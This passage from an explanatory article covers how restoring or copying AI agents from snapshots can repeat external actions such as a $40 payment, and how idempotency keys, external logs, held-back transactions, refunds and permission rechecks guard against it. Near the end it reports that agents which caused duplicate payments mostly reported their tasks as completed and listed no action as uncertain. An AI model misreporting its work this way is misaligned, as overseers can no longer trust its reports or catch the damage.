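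That list also has to survive restores. Zheng and colleagues mention a bug report for HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores secrets, in which a single-use token used to create a backup reappeared when someone restored the backup.

### Two copies from one snapshot

An operator can start several agents from one snapshot, and each begins with the same memory. This memory usually includes the state of a random-number generator, which determines all the numbers the generator will produce until the program adds new randomness. Brooker, Graf and colleagues (2021), in *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots*, explain what goes wrong when copies produce the same numbers:

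- Two copies give different records the same identifier, which can corrupt a database or mix up their logs.
- Copies that wait a random time before retrying all retry together and overload the service.
- Some encryption methods need a number that never occurs twice with the same key. If two copies use the same number, an attacker may be able to break the encryption.

Copies can also appear on a network with the same address, as FOSDEM's *#snapsafety* (2024), a set of slides by AWS engineers, points out.

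Copying an agent can cause the opposite of the payment failure in *ACRFence*. Suppose two copies of the coding agent work for different branches of the company, and each is approved to buy its own $40 table. If a program in the restored memory generates the reference numbers, both copies use the same one. The service may treat the second request as a repeat of the first and return the first receipt. The second copy then records a purchase that never took place.

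Virtual machines can receive a signal that someone has copied or restored them. The host gives each machine a random 128-bit number called a generation ID. According to the UAPI Group's specification, *UAPI.14 VMGenID*, the host changes this number after copying the machine or restoring it from a snapshot, but not after a pause. Linux responds to the change by adding new randomness to its own random number generator. At the time of a conference talk by Chalios (2022), this did not change the random number generators inside other programs or identifiers that already existed. AWS therefore advises developers to create identifiers and secrets only after a copy has started, and provides a startup step in which a program can replace old ones.

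Brooker and colleagues also describe a way for a program to mark parts of its memory to be erased before a snapshot. If it marks the state of its random number generator, that state is all zeros after the restore, so the generator starts again with new randomness. Marking passwords and keys the same way keeps them out of the snapshot.

A restored agent does not always need new randomness. If it replaces an agent that crashed during a payment, it should use the old reference number so that the service can recognise a repeat. If it is an additional copy making its own purchase, it needs a new number. The generation ID changes in both cases, so software that relies on it can't distinguish them, and the operator has to specify whether the restored agent is a replacement or an addition.

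### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is a reference number that makes it safe to repeat a request. For the $40 payment, it works like this:

1. The harness creates a key and saves it with the complete request before sending anything.
2. The payment service carries out the request and stores the result under that key.
3. If the harness's server fails, the restored harness sends the saved request again with the same key.
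4. The service finds the key and returns the stored result without paying again.

With a key, paying first is safe because the second request makes the payment only if the first never arrived.

A service can recognise a repeated request by its key only if it stores earlier requests to compare new ones against, as the payment company Adyen explains in its documentation. Services also differ in their rules. Stripe, another payment company, returns the first result for a key even if that result was a server error, according to its *Idempotent requests*. The billing company Chargebee recognises a repeated key for only 30 minutes, according to its own *Idempotent requests*. If the agent paid through such a service at 14:05 and an operator restored the agent at 15:00, repeating the request could lead to a second payment. Jena, Dalal and Tishkin propose a common format for these keys in web requests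 in *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field*, which is still a draft.

The key must also survive the rollback. If the operator returns to a checkpoint from before step 1, the harness no longer has the key and creates a new one. The harness can avoid this by deriving the key from something outside the recovery boundary, such as the approval's number in the company's purchasing system. It should also resend the saved request instead of having the model write it again, because a service may reject a reused key if the rest of the request has changed.

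Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well agents based on nine recent models use keys in 25,930 simulated tasks with lost replies, delayed requests and other faults. When every action accepted a key, the share of tasks with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries of delayed requests that reused the original key caused a duplicate. Duplicates did result from 68% of the 56 retries whose first request had no key, and from both retries for which the agent had made up a new key.

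These agents retried within one conversation, so they could still read the key they had used. A restored agent may no longer have that key, which makes it more important for the harness to manage the keys.

### A record of effects outside the checkpoint

If the payment service does not accept keys, the harness can keep its "about to pay" and "paid" entries in a log that the rollback does not change. After a restore, it compares the agent's next action with the log. If the log has neither entry for that payment, the harness makes the payment. If it has both, the harness gives the agent the recorded receipt. If it has only "about to pay", the harness cannot tell whether the payment went through and has to ask the service. The service must therefore let customers look up their payments, preferably by the customer's own reference.

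Even a correct answer from the service can mislead the agent if the request is still on its way. Suppose the original payment request is stuck in a queue. The restored agent checks at 14:10, finds no payment and pays. At 14:12 the original request reaches the front of the queue, and the service pays again. At 14:10 the agent had no way to tell whether the request was delayed or lost. Li proves that more checking cannot solve this. If an agent always pays again within some time T when it finds no payment, any request delayed long enough beyond T will cause a duplicate payment.

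In Li's tests, the six strongest models caused duplicates in 0.5% of tasks when the action had gone through and only the reply was lost, but in 56% when the request was still on its way.

Waiting helps if the service guarantees a maximum delay. When every delayed request took 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of the tasks right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting a full hour raised the figure only to 84%. In the same conditions, a harness that added keys got 94% right without waiting.

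Zheng and colleagues propose a log that also handles reworded requests. After a restore, a language model would compare each new request with the logged ones. If the amount and recipient are the same, the agent would receive the old receipt. If they differ, the software would block the request until someone confirms that the agent is starting a new line of work. The researchers have not built this system yet, and they acknowledge that the model could make mistakes or be deliberately tricked. Comparison is also impossible if the server fails before the payment reaches the log.

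### Holding a payment back

*Cordon* (2026) describes transactions for agents, which delay external actions until the software has checked the agent's work. For example, a payment request waits in a queue while the agent continues. If an operator rolls the agent back during that time, the software deletes the request and no money moves. If the checks succeed, the software saves the agent's changes and sends the request.

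This approach requires nothing of the payment service, but it can't hold back an action whose result the agent needs. The coding agent needs the tax table to correct the shop's code, so it can't do most of its work until the payment has gone through. Releasing the request also brings back the gap between making the payment and recording it. *Cordon* therefore attaches idempotency data to each released action, and uses audits or corrections to deal with actions that have already been sent.

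A stricter kind of transaction makes the payment and the record take effect together or not at all. The payment service first reserves the $40, then collects it only when the harness confirms that it has saved the reservation's number. If the harness's server fails before saving the number, the restored agent makes a new reservation and the old one expires. The company can't use the money while it is reserved. Some payment services can reserve money this way, but email has no equivalent step.

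### Refunds and other compensating actions

If a duplicate has already happened, the agent can try to offset it with a compensating action, such as a refund of the second $40 payment. This requires that the service offer refunds and that the agent have the payment number, which a rollback may have erased. Ding and colleagues argue that external commitments must remain traceable to the internal state that authorised them, which here means keeping payment numbers outside the checkpoint.

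The company also has to notice the duplicate, and it should not rely on the agent's report to do so. When agents caused a duplicate in Li's main experiment, they reported the task as completed in 90% of cases and listed no action as uncertain in 80%. A separate program can compare the approved purchases with the service's list of payments and flag any approval that has two payments.

A refund does not fully undo a duplicate charge. The charge may have overdrawn the account before the refund arrived, so Li counts refunded duplicates as duplicates. For an email, the best available compensation is usually a second email correcting the first.

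### Rechecking permissions after a restore

Before a restored agent acts on anything outside, the harness can check whether its saved permissions still hold. For the tax table, it would check with the purchasing system that the approval is still valid and unused, and with the seller that the price is still $40. This works only if both return current information. If the purchasing system records a payment only when the harness reports it, a crash between the payment and the report can leave the approval marked as unused.

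The check is most reliable when the service that moves the money performs it as part of the payment. The company could give the agent a card number that works only once, for up to $40. The card issuer would then reject a second payment, even if the restored agent still had the approval and used a new reference number. The card limits only payments, so the agent might still send the seller the same order twice.
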